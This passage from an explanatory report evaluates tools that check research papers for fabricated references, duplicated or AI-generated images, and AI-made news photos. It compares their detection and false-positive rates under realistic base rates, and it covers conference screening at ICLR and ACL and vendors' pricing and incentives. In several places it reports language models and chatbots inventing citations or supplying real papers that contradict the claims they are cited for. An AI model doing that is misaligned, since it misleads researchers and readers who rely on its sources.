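They think the true rates are very likely higher, because their matching was lenient. They counted a work as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing its title, so the non-existent paper with 43 citations could have passed.

If 0.4% of references are fabricated, 1,000 papers with 40 references each contain 160 fabricated references. A checker that catches 90% of these and also flags 5% of the real references would flag 144 fabricated references and 1,992 real ones, so only 7% of its flags would be correct.

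The base rate for whole papers is higher, since one fabricated reference is enough to count a paper. USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference, rejected 21 of the 1,181 valid submissions in its first round (1.8%) for fabricated references, according to Stringhini and Blackburn. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found fabricated references in 2.3% of papers at SIGCSE TS 2026, a conference on computing education, and noted that most of the suspicious-looking references were real. An audit cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that the share at three language-technology conferences rose from 0.28% of papers in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

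Medical journals seem to have a lower rate. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in early 2026. A buyer should therefore use the base rate for its own field and update it often.

### GPTZero's scans and the "99 out of 100" claim

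GPTZero has run its reference checker, Hallucination Check, on papers from two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and the scans also served as publicity. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, covers 300 of the roughly 20,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The tool flagged 90 papers for at least one reference that seemed not to exist online. People checked these and confirmed a fabricated reference in 50 of them.

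Of the flagged papers, 56% contained a confirmed fabrication. The other 40 make up 16% of the 250 papers without one. Some of those 40 may have had badly flawed references, because GPTZero didn't count a reference as fabricated if its title and authors clearly matched a real work, however wrong the other details were.

The 56% share of correct flags would be much lower at most conferences. A sixth of these 300 papers had a fabricated reference, compared with about 2% in the audits above. If 2% of papers had one and the tool flagged all of those plus 16% of the rest, only 11% of its flags would be correct.

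The second scan covered 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 confirmed fabricated references, two of which name the author as "Firstname Lastname and Others". It gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), a study of the same 100 references, counts 53.

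This list used a broader definition than the ICLR scan. It counted references with altered author lists, so some of the cited papers exist. One listed paper's authors later said they had made a mistake in generating the reference, and supplied the real work they had meant to cite.

The 100 references are a minimum, since GPTZero says it found hundreds. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) scanned the accepted papers of several conferences with RefChecker, their open-source tool. They estimate that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 has at least two "likely" fabricated references. GPTZero confirmed at least one fabricated reference in about 1% of the papers it scanned. Both figures can be right if GPTZero published only some of what it found, but RefChecker may also have counted some real works as fabricated.

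In both articles, GPTZero claims that Hallucination Check has an "extremely low false negative rate" and catches 99 out of 100 flawed references. Like the 99% the company claims for its text detector, this is a detection rate, not an overall accuracy. GPTZero also says in both articles that the false-positive rate is "higher", because the tool flags anything it can't verify online, but doesn't give a number.

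The 99% is the share of flawed references that the tool catches, and it doesn't show how many honest papers the tool flags. Reading it as accuracy would suggest 200 false accusations in 20,000 submissions, which is far too low. If the tool flagged 16% of 20,000 honest papers, as the ICLR scan suggests, it would wrongly flag about 3,200. To wrongly flag only 200, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.025% per reference.

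Those 3,200 flags would only become accusations if nobody checked them, and GPTZero itself recommends that a person check each one.

### The HALLMARK benchmark

Kim and colleagues built HALLMARK, a set of 2,526 real and fabricated references, to compare checkers on the same material. They tested one simple DOI lookup and 12 general-purpose language models, but no commercial reference checker. The models had to judge each reference without searching for it. The table shows some results from one part of the set, and the share of flags that would be right if 2% of references were fabricated.

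| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Right flags at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 caught as many fabrications as Claude Opus 4.7, but if 2% of references were fabricated, its flags would be little more accurate than picking references at random. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose flags were the most accurate of the 13 models', would be wrong in five out of six flags. The 2% assumption favors the models, because it is higher than any of the rates that Zhao and colleagues estimated.

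With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more fabricated references but also flagged more real ones, because it tended to flag a work as soon as one database had no record of it.

GPT-5.1's false-positive rate was 41% in the main test, where most of the real references dated from 2021 to 2023, but 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Seven other models wrongly flagged between 59% and 89% of the newer papers. Many of these papers appeared after the models' training ended, and the models treated unfamiliar work as fake. The two Claude models, whose training data was among the most recent, wrongly flagged only 7% and 12%.

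The exact percentages are not very stable. In a smaller test, rewording the instructions lowered GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of the real references in May 2026 and 15% in September, under the same model name. The ranking of the models hardly changed with the wording, so it is more reliable than any single rate.

The ranking of tools changed with the definition of a fabricated reference. About a quarter of HALLMARK's fake references point to a real work but get some details wrong, such as the conference where it appeared. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on those entries as false positives, 16 of 20 tool set-ups changed rank. The original leader, which ran bibtex-updater and then used a language model for doubtful cases, fell behind bibtex-updater alone because it had flagged 99% of these entries, compared with 60% for bibtex-updater.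 Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, and they say its scores are probably too favourable for that reason.

Conferences disagree about the definition too. According to Kim and colleagues, ICML, another machine-learning conference, counts a reference as fabricated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title, so a real paper cited with the wrong authors doesn't count. ICLR's definition also covers real works with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". The same bibliography could therefore be acceptable at one conference and get a paper rejected at another. A buyer has to choose a definition before comparing tools, since a journal that wants to correct its references needs a stricter checker than a journal that only wants to catch invented ones.

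### GPTZero and other checkers in CiteAudit

CiteAudit is the main test of a commercial reference checker. Shi and colleagues ran GPTZero, several general-purpose language models and their own checker on two sets of references. The generated set had 2,500 fakes, made by altering real references, and 3,586 real references. The real-world set had 467 faulty references from actual papers and 2,889 correct ones.

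| Checker | Fakes caught (generated) | Real references flagged (generated) | Fakes caught (real-world) | Real references flagged (real-world) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| CiteAudit's own checker | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

GPTZero's detection rate of 72% is far below the 99% it claims. Part of the gap is probably because Shi and colleagues often also count a reference with the wrong venue or year as fake. That broader definition doesn't explain the false positives as easily. A tool that wrongly flagged 17% of real references would flag almost every paper with 40 of them, but GPTZero flagged only 30% of the ICLR papers. This may be because the ICLR scan counted only references that seemed not to exist, while CiteAudit also counted milder warnings.

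A perfect score on one test set is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the generated set, which would normally put its false-positive rate below 0.1%, but it flagged nearly half of the real references in the real-world set.

The table warrants caution. Shi and colleagues designed both the test and the checker that scored highest on it. They also argue that the generated fakes resemble real-world ones, citing GPTZero's equal detection rates on the two sets, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught a far smaller share of the real-world fakes. Gemini 3 Pro's detection rates on the two sets differ by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point, even though the smaller set has only 467 fakes and chance alone would usually produce a gap of a point or more.

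The results for CiteAudit's own checker also changed between versions of the study. In an earlier version, cited in The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, the checker caught all 467 real-world fakes and wrongly flagged 100 real references. In the later version, it caught 444 fakes and wrongly flagged 149 real references.

Free tools have similar problems. Badalova and Mayr, who had no checker of their own to promote, tested five on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 correct and 33 with problems.

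| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Correct references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The test was small, and the problems included wrong venues as well as fabrications. The tool with the fewest false flags still flagged 28% of the correct references and missed nearly half of the faulty ones.

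### How ICLR and ACL used their checkers

ICLR screened its 2026 submissions with an automated system that extracted the references and checked them against several databases and web search results. In its review of the process, ICLR writes that the system had a "significant false positive rate" but doesn't give the figure. It gives the example of papers whose titles the authors had translated into English.

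Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, checked the flagged references first. The programme chairs then checked all of them again, so at least three people reviewed each paper with a flag. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication, which means the chairs rejected it without a normal decision on its merits, but authors could appeal.

ICLR desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for all kinds of violations, so it rejected at most 4% of submissions for fabricated references. That is far below the share GPTZero found, which was a sixth of the 300 papers it checked. However, authors also withdrew 5,042 submissions, some of which may have contained fabricated references.

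ICLR doesn't name the system that produced the false positives, so they shouldn't be attributed to GPTZero. According to GPTZero's founder, ICLR has hired the company to check future submissions (Fortune, 2026).

ACL, a leading conference on language technology, acted much later in the process. It had already desk-rejected some submissions to its 2026 meeting after reviewers spotted fabricated references. During final checks on accepted papers, it found more than 100 that cited non-existent works. An automated system flagged the references, and senior organisers confirmed by hand that the works did not exist. ACL then rejected the papers, although it acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. After a meeting with the ACL executive, it later added that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

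ACL doesn't name its system either. One of its four programme chairs, David Jurgens, developed HalRef, which flagged 53 of the 71 correct references in Badalova and Mayr's test. If ACL used anything similar, its human reviewers must have cleared many real references.

Human review was essential at both conferences, but the penalties were still harsh. A researcher can lose a publication over one bad reference that a co-author added. In its statement, ACL treats a fabricated reference as a breach of its ethics policy regardless of who or what produced it. This rule is defensible because researchers can easily check their own references. But it makes the definition of a fabricated reference very important, and Kim and colleagues note that ACL hasn't published one.

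### The cost of checking, and what a match can't prove

Running a checker costs little. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of RefChecker at about $0.04 a paper in one scan of a whole conference, so 20,000 submissions would cost about $800. Human review is the expensive part. In the example above, 1,000 papers produced 2,136 flags, which would take about 178 hours to check at five minutes each.

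A journal or conference can reduce that work by reading references from authors' source files instead of PDFs, and by flagging a reference only when several databases agree. It can also ask authors for a link to each flagged work or a copy of it. Honest authors can usually answer in a few minutes, and editors then need to check only the remaining entries. Authors can also run a free checker before they submit.

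Even a perfect checker would establish only that a work exists and that the entry describes it correctly, not that the work supports the claim citing it. A researcher who asks a chatbot for a source may get a real paper on the right topic that contradicts the claim, and that reference will pass every step. HALLMARK and İlter's audit both leave out whether cited works support the claims, because checking this means reading them. An editor with limited time could read only the few references on which a paper's main argument depends.

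## Screening images for manipulation and AI generation

Proofig and Imagetwin, the best-known image-screening tools for research papers, now flag both copied and AI-generated images, but the evidence for their accuracy is much better for copies. An editor can check a reported copy, just as they can check a fabricated reference. If the software reports that two panels in a paper show the same cells, anyone can compare them side by side, whereas a panel flagged as AI-generated has no second picture to compare it with.

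The tools do three jobs:

- Within a paper, they look for an image, or part of one, that appears twice, and for signs of alteration, such as pieces of different pictures joined into one.
- Across papers, they compare each figure with a database of published ones.
- To find AI images, they use trained classifiers, as the text detectors do.

### How software finds a copy

The vendors' algorithms are proprietary, but published research systems show how matching usually works:

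1. Extract the figures from the PDF and cut them into panels.
2. Find distinctive points in each panel, such as the edge of a cell, and describe the pixels around each point as a list of numbers.
3. Look for points elsewhere with nearly the same description.
4. Test whether the pairs of points fit a single movement of the whole image.

If one panel is a copy of another, perhaps rotated or stretched, the same formula takes every point to its partner:

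$$\mathbf{x}' = A\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{t}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a point's position in one panel and $\mathbf{x}'$ is the matching point's position in the other. The 2×2 matrix $A$ rotates and stretches the image, and $\mathbf{t}$ shifts it. Together, $A$ and $\mathbf{t}$ contain six unknown numbers. Each pair of points gives two equations, so three pairs nearly always fit some choice of $A$ and $\mathbf{t}$, even if the images are unrelated. A good fit begins to count as evidence only when there are at least four pairs. One method for biomedical images, which *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* uses as a baseline, discards matches based on three or fewer points.

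Finding images copied from other papers is harder than finding duplicates within one paper because it takes many more comparisons. A paper with 20 images contains 190 pairs. Imagetwin's database holds over 100 million figures, according to the tool's entry on the website of STM, a publishers' association, so checking the same 20 images against it takes over two billion comparisons. If unrelated images matched by chance once in a billion comparisons, the database search would produce about two false matches per paper, while the search within the paper would produce almost none. The database search therefore needs a stricter threshold, which makes it miss more real copies. It also can't find a copy if the original isn't in the database.

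### When a match is innocent

Many matches are real copies with a harmless explanation. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) screened its journals' accepted manuscripts with Imagetwin for a year. Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) report in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* that the most common causes of duplication were placeholder images that authors forgot to replace and control images that they deliberately reused within a large experiment. A control shows the result without the treatment, and several panels can share one if the legend says so. Authors may also reuse a published figure if they credit it and have permission.

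Other duplicates are filing mistakes. Octym, a manuscript-review service from Proofig, gives the example of a researcher who picks the wrong file from a folder containing "ctrl_2.tif" and "ctrl_2b.tif". The software correctly detects that the pixels match but can't determine the reason.

Compression can cause a different kind of error. It removes fine detail, so two separate but similar images may end up looking like copies.

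To rule out false matches, ASM's image specialist first inspects the two images by eye, then places one over the other in Adobe Photoshop and uses the "Difference" function. For each pixel, this calculates

$$D(x,y) = |A(x,y) - B(x,y)|$$

where $A$ and $B$ are now the brightness values of the two images. If they are identical, $D$ is zero everywhere and the screen turns black. Two separate photographs of similar cells leave a visible pattern. An accused author can repeat the test in a few minutes without access to Imagetwin.

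### What publishers found

Chaturvedi and colleagues note that the *Science* journals use Proofig. Springer Nature has been developing its own image tool, SnapShot, according to Creative Bloq's *Can you tell which is the AI-generated image?*. Slides on the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) website call human involvement indispensable. The two publishers with the most detailed published results both had staff review every flag.

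The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) used Proofig at nine journals from January 2021 to May 2022. An editor ran the tool on 1,367 manuscripts that were close to acceptance and contained suitable images, discarded flags that seemed wrong, and sent the rest to the authors. As Evanko, in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication*, reports, the journals queried 207 manuscripts, or 15% of those screened:

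| Outcome | Queries |
|---|---|
| Authors said the duplication was unintentional | 131 |
| Authors said it was intentional, for presentation | 58 |
| The images were not duplicates | 12 |
| Authors gave no explanation or were still investigating | 5 |

The journals rejected the last five manuscripts or the authors withdrew them. In the other cases of duplication, the authors corrected the paper. The published categories do not account for one query.

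About 94% of the queries therefore concerned real duplications, and the authors said most of those were honest mistakes. Some may have lied, since a dishonest author could also claim to have picked the wrong file. Proofig gives a more favourable account, with slightly different counts, and reports no evidence of intentional manipulation in 98% of cases. That figure includes cases in which authors said they had duplicated an image on purpose for presentation.

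ASM's pilot covered 15 journals from March 2023 to March 2024. Of 2,627 accepted manuscripts with suitable images, 410 had some problem with a figure and 248 (9.4%) had duplicated images. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the duplication rate as 3.9%, but that is a share of all 6,416 manuscripts ASM accepted, including those it didn't screen with Imagetwin. They conclude from this figure that the rate hasn't risen since a 2016 study found 3.8%.

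Authors resolved nearly all of the 410 problems by correcting the figure or the text. Twelve cases went to the journals' editors, who let some authors substitute data from other runs of the experiment and asked others to repeat it. ASM revoked six acceptances (0.23% of the manuscripts screened) because the authors had no satisfactory explanation or couldn't provide the original data. It has since moved the screening to the revision stage, so authors hear about problems before acceptance.

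Neither publisher reports how many flags its staff discarded before contacting authors. The 94% figure is therefore for Proofig and an editor working together, and the false-positive rate of either tool alone is unknown. A journal that buys one of these tools should count all the flags it raises, including those that staff discard.

Screening also takes staff time. ASM spent an average of 1.5 hours on each figure problem, or roughly 600 hours for the year, and handling a duplication typically took 14 emails. But a problem that surfaces after publication can take up to ten hours. In Evanko's test, five editors checked 27 manuscripts by hand, taking 8 minutes per manuscript and finding 5 duplications. They then checked the same manuscripts with Proofig, taking 4.4 minutes per manuscript and finding 11, though having already seen the manuscripts may have made them quicker.

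### What the tools miss

Sholto David, who looks for image problems in published research, compared his own inspection with Imagetwin's in *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports*. He checked 1,540 articles by eye, then ran the software on those with relevant images. According to the abstract published in For Better Science (2023), 715 articles had such images, and 115 of these (16%) contained inappropriate duplications. David found 41 of the 115 only after using Imagetwin.

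David therefore found at most 64% of the articles with duplications by eye, and he has had far more practice than most peer reviewers. The comparison doesn't show Imagetwin's detection rate, because nobody knows how many duplications both David and the software missed. Rittman, Tatarian and Gabrielson also point out in *PREreview of A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication* that the same person checked the images manually and judged the software's flags, which could have biased the result.

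In a larger study, *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) checked 608 articles on a type of brain haemorrhage, some of them by eye and then all of them with Imagetwin software. They judged 243 (40%) to be problematic, nearly all because of images. Imagetwin missed some of the problems that people found by eye.

The software's results also depended on how and when the researchers used it. Sometimes a scan of the whole PDF missed a duplication that a scan of a single high-resolution figure found, and sometimes the reverse happened. Imagetwin's database grew from 50 to 75 million images during the eight months of checking, and its algorithm changed, so the researchers scanned every article several times. Imagetwin also compared the 608 articles directly with each other, in case its database lacked some. A journal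 that scans each manuscript only once would probably miss more duplications than they did.

At ASM, only about 5% of duplications involved a previously published article, but in the haemorrhage studies, 133 of the 239 articles with image problems shared an image with a different article. A mislabelled folder can explain a repeated panel within one paper more easily than the same tissue appearing in two papers as different experiments. Aquarius and colleagues therefore treat all the problematic articles as potential misconduct requiring investigation, whereas AACR and ASM could usually settle the matter with a corrected figure. ASM's figures come from a broad set of journals and the haemorrhage study's from one troubled field, so neither rate necessarily applies to a buyer's own submissions.

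Mass General Brigham, a hospital group that offers Imagetwin to its researchers, says in *What is Imagetwin?* that the tool's false-negative rate is "notable" even for the images it handles best, and may be considerably higher for others, such as scatterplots. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a paper's figures are sound.

### AI-generated research images

Matching doesn't work on a wholly AI-generated image, because there is no original. Bitesize Bio, a website for laboratory scientists, explains that such images also lack the repeated blocks of pixels and other traces that manual editing leaves.

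Proofig's *AI-Generated Image Detection* gives these rates for its classifiers:

| Type of image | AI images detected | Real images flagged | Real images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 95.41% | 0.0093% | 200,000 |
| Western blots | 97.68% | 0.0020% | 250,000 |

A western blot is a picture of dark bands that show which proteins a sample contains. The false-positive rates correspond to about 19 microscopy images and 5 blots wrongly flagged, and the test sets are large enough to support rates that low. But Proofig doesn't say how many AI images it tested or which systems generated them, so the detection rates are harder to interpret. The company previously claimed 98% detection and 0.02% false positives for microscopy. It may have since raised its threshold for flagging an image, or the newer AI images may be harder to detect.

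Even at these rates, many flags could be wrong if AI images are rare. Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 papers with 30 microscopy panels each, and one panel in 10,000 is AI-generated. Proofig would catch about 29 of the 30 AI panels and wrongly flag 28 real ones.

There appears to be no independent test of how well Proofig or Imagetwin detects AI-generated images. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who uses both tools to look for duplications, told Times Higher Education (*New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*, 2026) that they "have trouble" with AI images. She said they sometimes miss an AI image or flag it with low confidence, and may flag low-contrast images from older papers that are probably real. This is one expert's experience rather than a measurement, but it is hard to reconcile with a detection rate above 95%.

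General-purpose image detectors have performed poorly in tests on western blots. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, took 48 real blots from 2015 and had ChatGPT generate 48 fakes in May 2024. He cropped each image to four lanes (the columns of a blot), ran it through three free detectors, then cropped it to two lanes and ran it again. He counted an image as flagged as AI-generated if it scored above 50%.

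| Detector | Real blots flagged, four lanes | AI blots missed, four lanes | Real blots flagged, two lanes | AI blots missed, two lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 22 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Hive Moderation | 6 | 39 | 4 | 46 |
| Illuminarty | 28 | 14 | 8 | 38 |

Cropping the images changed many verdicts, even though it left the remaining pixels unaltered. On blots with four lanes, the detector Is It AI? caught nearly every fake, but it also flagged many genuine blots. If one blot in ten were AI-generated, only 19% of those it flagged would be fakes.

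Newer fakes are even harder to detect. In April 2026, Luo, Tang and colleagues gave 52 real pictures of blots and tumours to ChatGPT Images 2.0 and asked it to change the result, for example by reversing the trend in a protein (*Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*). A successful fake usually took five to ten attempts, and they kept only the successful ones.

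The best detector, AI or Not, had an AUC of 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5. Is It AI? had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.90 in Gosselin's test. Illuminarty did no better than guessing. Twenty-four researchers with PhDs also did no better than guessing, on average calling 38.5% of both the altered and the real images fake.

These results shouldn't be applied to Proofig, which trains its detector for research images. But they show that a journal can't replace Proofig with a free website or its reviewers' judgement, and that a useful test of Proofig should include real images altered by AI as well as images generated entirely by AI.

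When software flags a match between two image regions, an editor can compare them, and the software's reliability then no longer matters. Editors can't check an AI score this way. They have to take it on trust, and a score from a tool whose error rate is unknown is very weak evidence. *AI-generated figures in science* (2026), from Proofig's own service Octym, also describes the result as probability, not proof.

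The editor's best next step is to ask for the original data. Luo and colleagues want journals to require uncropped blots and time-stamped photographs at submission. A determined forger could generate those too, but would have to make them consistent with each other and with the rest of the paper. Honest researchers may no longer have the files for old papers, so missing files don't prove manipulation.

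Even proof of AI use may not establish misconduct. The computer scientist Jinjin Gu told Times Higher Education that AI may have been used to remove noise from a real photograph or increase its resolution. Whether that breaks the rules depends on the journal, and a disclosed AI illustration may not break any rules.

### Detectors for news photographs

Newsrooms and platforms use general-purpose detectors, and a wrong flag can discredit real evidence. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five of them for NewsGuard in spring 2026, using 15 real images of the US–Iran war from reliable sources. It also used AI to make two edited versions of each image, a light edit that improved the lighting and blurred the background, and a heavy edit that changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike. The table shows how many of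 the 15 each tool labelled as AI-generated.

| Detector | Real | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |

(NewsGuard gives Hive's last result as nine images but also as 73%, which would be eleven.)

Hive and Sightengine flagged no real photographs, but they missed the largest number of heavily edited ones. ScamAI flagged 12 heavily edited photographs and 6 real ones, so its flag only doubles the odds that someone has used AI to change what a picture shows. These figures are rough because each group had only 15 images. Hive's and Sightengine's results on real photographs rule out only false-positive rates above about 18%.

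The results in the middle column depend partly on how "AI-generated" is defined. AI did edit those photographs, so a flag is correct if the term includes any use of AI. But a reader who sees the label will probably conclude that the pictured event didn't happen. Using several tools doesn't solve the problem, because at least one disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images.

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports a broader test of more than a dozen detectors and chatbots, using over 1,000 scans of images, video and audio. The tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones. Most missed AI alterations to real photographs, including those in a picture of an arrested woman that the White House had posted.

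Two cases from 2026 show that watermark checks can wrongly flag images as AI-generated and can also miss AI-generated ones, although watermarks should give firmer evidence. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's SynthID detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied this, and Google updated the tool. *Meta AI detector fails to spot its own cropped images* (The News International, 2026) reports a Reuters analysis which found that Meta's detector routinely failed to recognise cropped pictures from Meta's own image generator, although Meta says it can.

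### Real images dismissed as fakes

The best-known case of a detector labelling a real photograph as fake dates from October 2023. After Hamas attacked Israel, Israeli government accounts posted a photograph of what they said was the burnt body of a baby killed in the attack. 404 Media's *AI images detectors are being used to discredit the real horrors* reports that a free detector labelled it AI-generated. Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at UC Berkeley, found no sign of AI in it.

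The label still helped people who wanted to dismiss the photograph. The New York Times writes that doubts about it had become widespread by the time several experts said it was probably real. The detector gave no reasons that others could check, so people who saw its verdict had to choose between trusting the software and trusting Farid.

Hive, which did well on real photographs in NewsGuard's test, also misjudged a real video during the Iran war. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Hive gave it a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and social media users cited the score as proof that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background probably caused the error. Other pictures and footage of the same café confirmed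 that the video was real, and anyone could repeat the comparison.

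## Weighing the vendor's interests before signing

When nobody can check a detector's verdict, everyone who acts on it is relying on the vendor. Vendors have good reasons to keep false accusations rare, since these end up in newspapers and courtrooms, but less reason to reduce misses or to help an accused person challenge a flag. A buyer can correct some of this imbalance in the contract.

### Who pays for each kind of error

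The university buys the detector, but the cost of its errors falls largely on people who had no say in the purchase.

| Error | Who bears the cost | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| False flag | The accused student or author, and the staff who investigate | The accused, at once |
| Miss | Honest students, who compete with AI-written work, and the university's reputation | Often nobody |

Students who are wrongly flagged know it but often can't prove it. The university then can't tell these flags from correct ones, so both make the software look useful.

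Students also have to work to avoid being flagged. CalMatters' *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025) reports that nearly all of the more than a dozen undergraduates interviewed had a strategy for this. One adds typos to her essays, and many run their work through several online detectors before submitting it, so the fear of a false flag brings vendors more users.

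How cautious a detector should be depends on how bad each error is. Suppose the probability that AI wrote a text is $p$, a false flag costs $c_f$ and a miss costs $c_m$. Flagging the text has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_f$, and letting it pass has an expected cost of $p\,c_m$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told Bloomberg that the company treats false alarms as ten times worse than misses (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI detector Pangram raises $50M from a16z, months after a $9M round*). At that ratio, Pangram should flag a text only if it is at least 91% likely to be AI-written. For a college that expels flagged students, a false alarm might be 100 times worse than a miss, which would raise the cut-off to 99%. A college that only invites them to a conversation could accept a much lower cut-off. Pangram sets one default for both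 colleges, and neither kind of error harms it directly.

### What the vendors earn

Turnitin is by far the largest vendor. *Bundling Detection Beats Standalone Detectors*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts Turnitin's 2024 revenue at $203 million from 17,000 institutions, or about $12,000 each. CalMatters and The Markup found that 57 Californian institutions had spent more than $15 million on Turnitin, though most supplied records for only three to seven years.

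In 2023, Turnitin gave all customers its AI detector under their existing contracts at no extra cost. The following winter, during contract talks with the California State University system, it announced that the free trial would end on June 1, 2024. Alvarado (2024) reported this to staff at San Francisco State University in *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability*, and the campus then lost the feature.

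The Markup's *Turnitin charged colleges vastly different amounts to detect plagarism* (2025) reports that only six Cal State campuses bought the AI upgrade at first. When a Cal State official said the others couldn't afford it, Turnitin offered another 13% off if the whole system bought it, and 16 more campuses got the detector. The discounted upgrade added about 41 cents per student to the price of the plagiarism checker. In 2025 the system spent $163,000 on AI detection, about 15% of its Turnitin bill.

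Prices vary a lot between customers:

| Customer | Product and year | Price per student |
|---|---|---|
| City University of New York | Plagiarism checker, 2021–22 | $1.79 |
| UC Berkeley | Plagiarism checker, 2021–22 | $2.11 |
| Cal State Long Beach | Plagiarism checker, 2021–22 | $3.03 |
| UC Irvine, continuing education | Plagiarism checker, 2021–22 | $6.50 |
| Cal State system | With AI detector, 2025 | $3.12 |
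| South Orange County colleges | With AI detector, 2025 | $3.57 |

Turnitin didn't answer The Markup's questions about pricing. Michel Davidoff, who used to negotiate technology purchases for Cal State, said vendors want famous universities' logos on their websites, which is why small colleges get the worst deals.

The licence often costs less than the staff time spent investigating flagged work. At 41 cents per student, AI detection costs a university with 20,000 students about $8,200 a year. If an investigation takes two hours, as a Melbourne tutor estimated, and staff time costs $50 an hour, 82 investigations cost as much as the licence.

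GPTZero attracted individual teachers before it won larger contracts. Sacra estimates that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, rose from $6.8 million at the end of 2024 to $24 million in 2025, helped by a deal that gave 1.7 million teachers' union members access. *Superhuman buys GPTZero* (Dina, 2026) reports that by June 2026 this revenue had reached $30 million and the company had 30 staff and 19 million registered users. That is less than $2 a year per registered user, so most of them probably pay nothing.

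Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, agreed to buy GPTZero that month for an undisclosed price. *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a source who said the deal returned at least ten times the $13.5 million GPTZero had raised.

Pangram has raised about $63 million in total. Its reported valuation rose from about $50 million in July 2026 to $250 million in December.

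### Testing what the incentives predict

If a vendor loses customers over publicised false accusations but rarely over AI-generated content it fails to detect, it has an incentive to set cautious thresholds, advertise its false-positive rate, and disclose little about what it misses.

The leading vendors' thresholds mostly fit an interest in avoiding false flags on human text. On Pangram's own benchmarks, the rate at which Pangram 4 misses AI text is about 80 times the rate at which it flags human text. GPTZero changes its low-confidence "AI" verdicts to "human". CalMatters reports that Turnitin had become more conservative about flagging text by mid-2025, which was part of the reason it missed much of the AI writing it scanned.

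But vendors can't ignore misses altogether, because a college that sees obvious AI essays go unflagged may not renew its contract. Adam Kaiserman, who teaches English at College of the Canyons near Los Angeles, told CalMatters that Turnitin isn't good at catching invented quotations, the clearest sign of AI use. In October 2025 and February 2026, Turnitin changed its model to catch more AI text.

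Vendors advertise their performance on the type of error that hurts their buyers. Those that sell to schools emphasize low false positive rates. Pangram put its false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 in the first sentence of its July press release. Originality.ai sells mainly to web publishers, who lose money when they pay a freelancer to write and receive AI text. A false positive would hurt the freelancer, who isn't the customer. The company's website quotes a customer praising a "100% detection rate".

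Disclosure fits the prediction less well. Turnitin does publish little about its misses, but Pangram and GPTZero publish detailed results and let outsiders run large tests. They probably have more to gain from openness than Turnitin, because they must persuade new customers to choose them. Turnitin is already built into the systems where students submit their work, and it scans every assignment there by default.

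### Investigations that advertise the product

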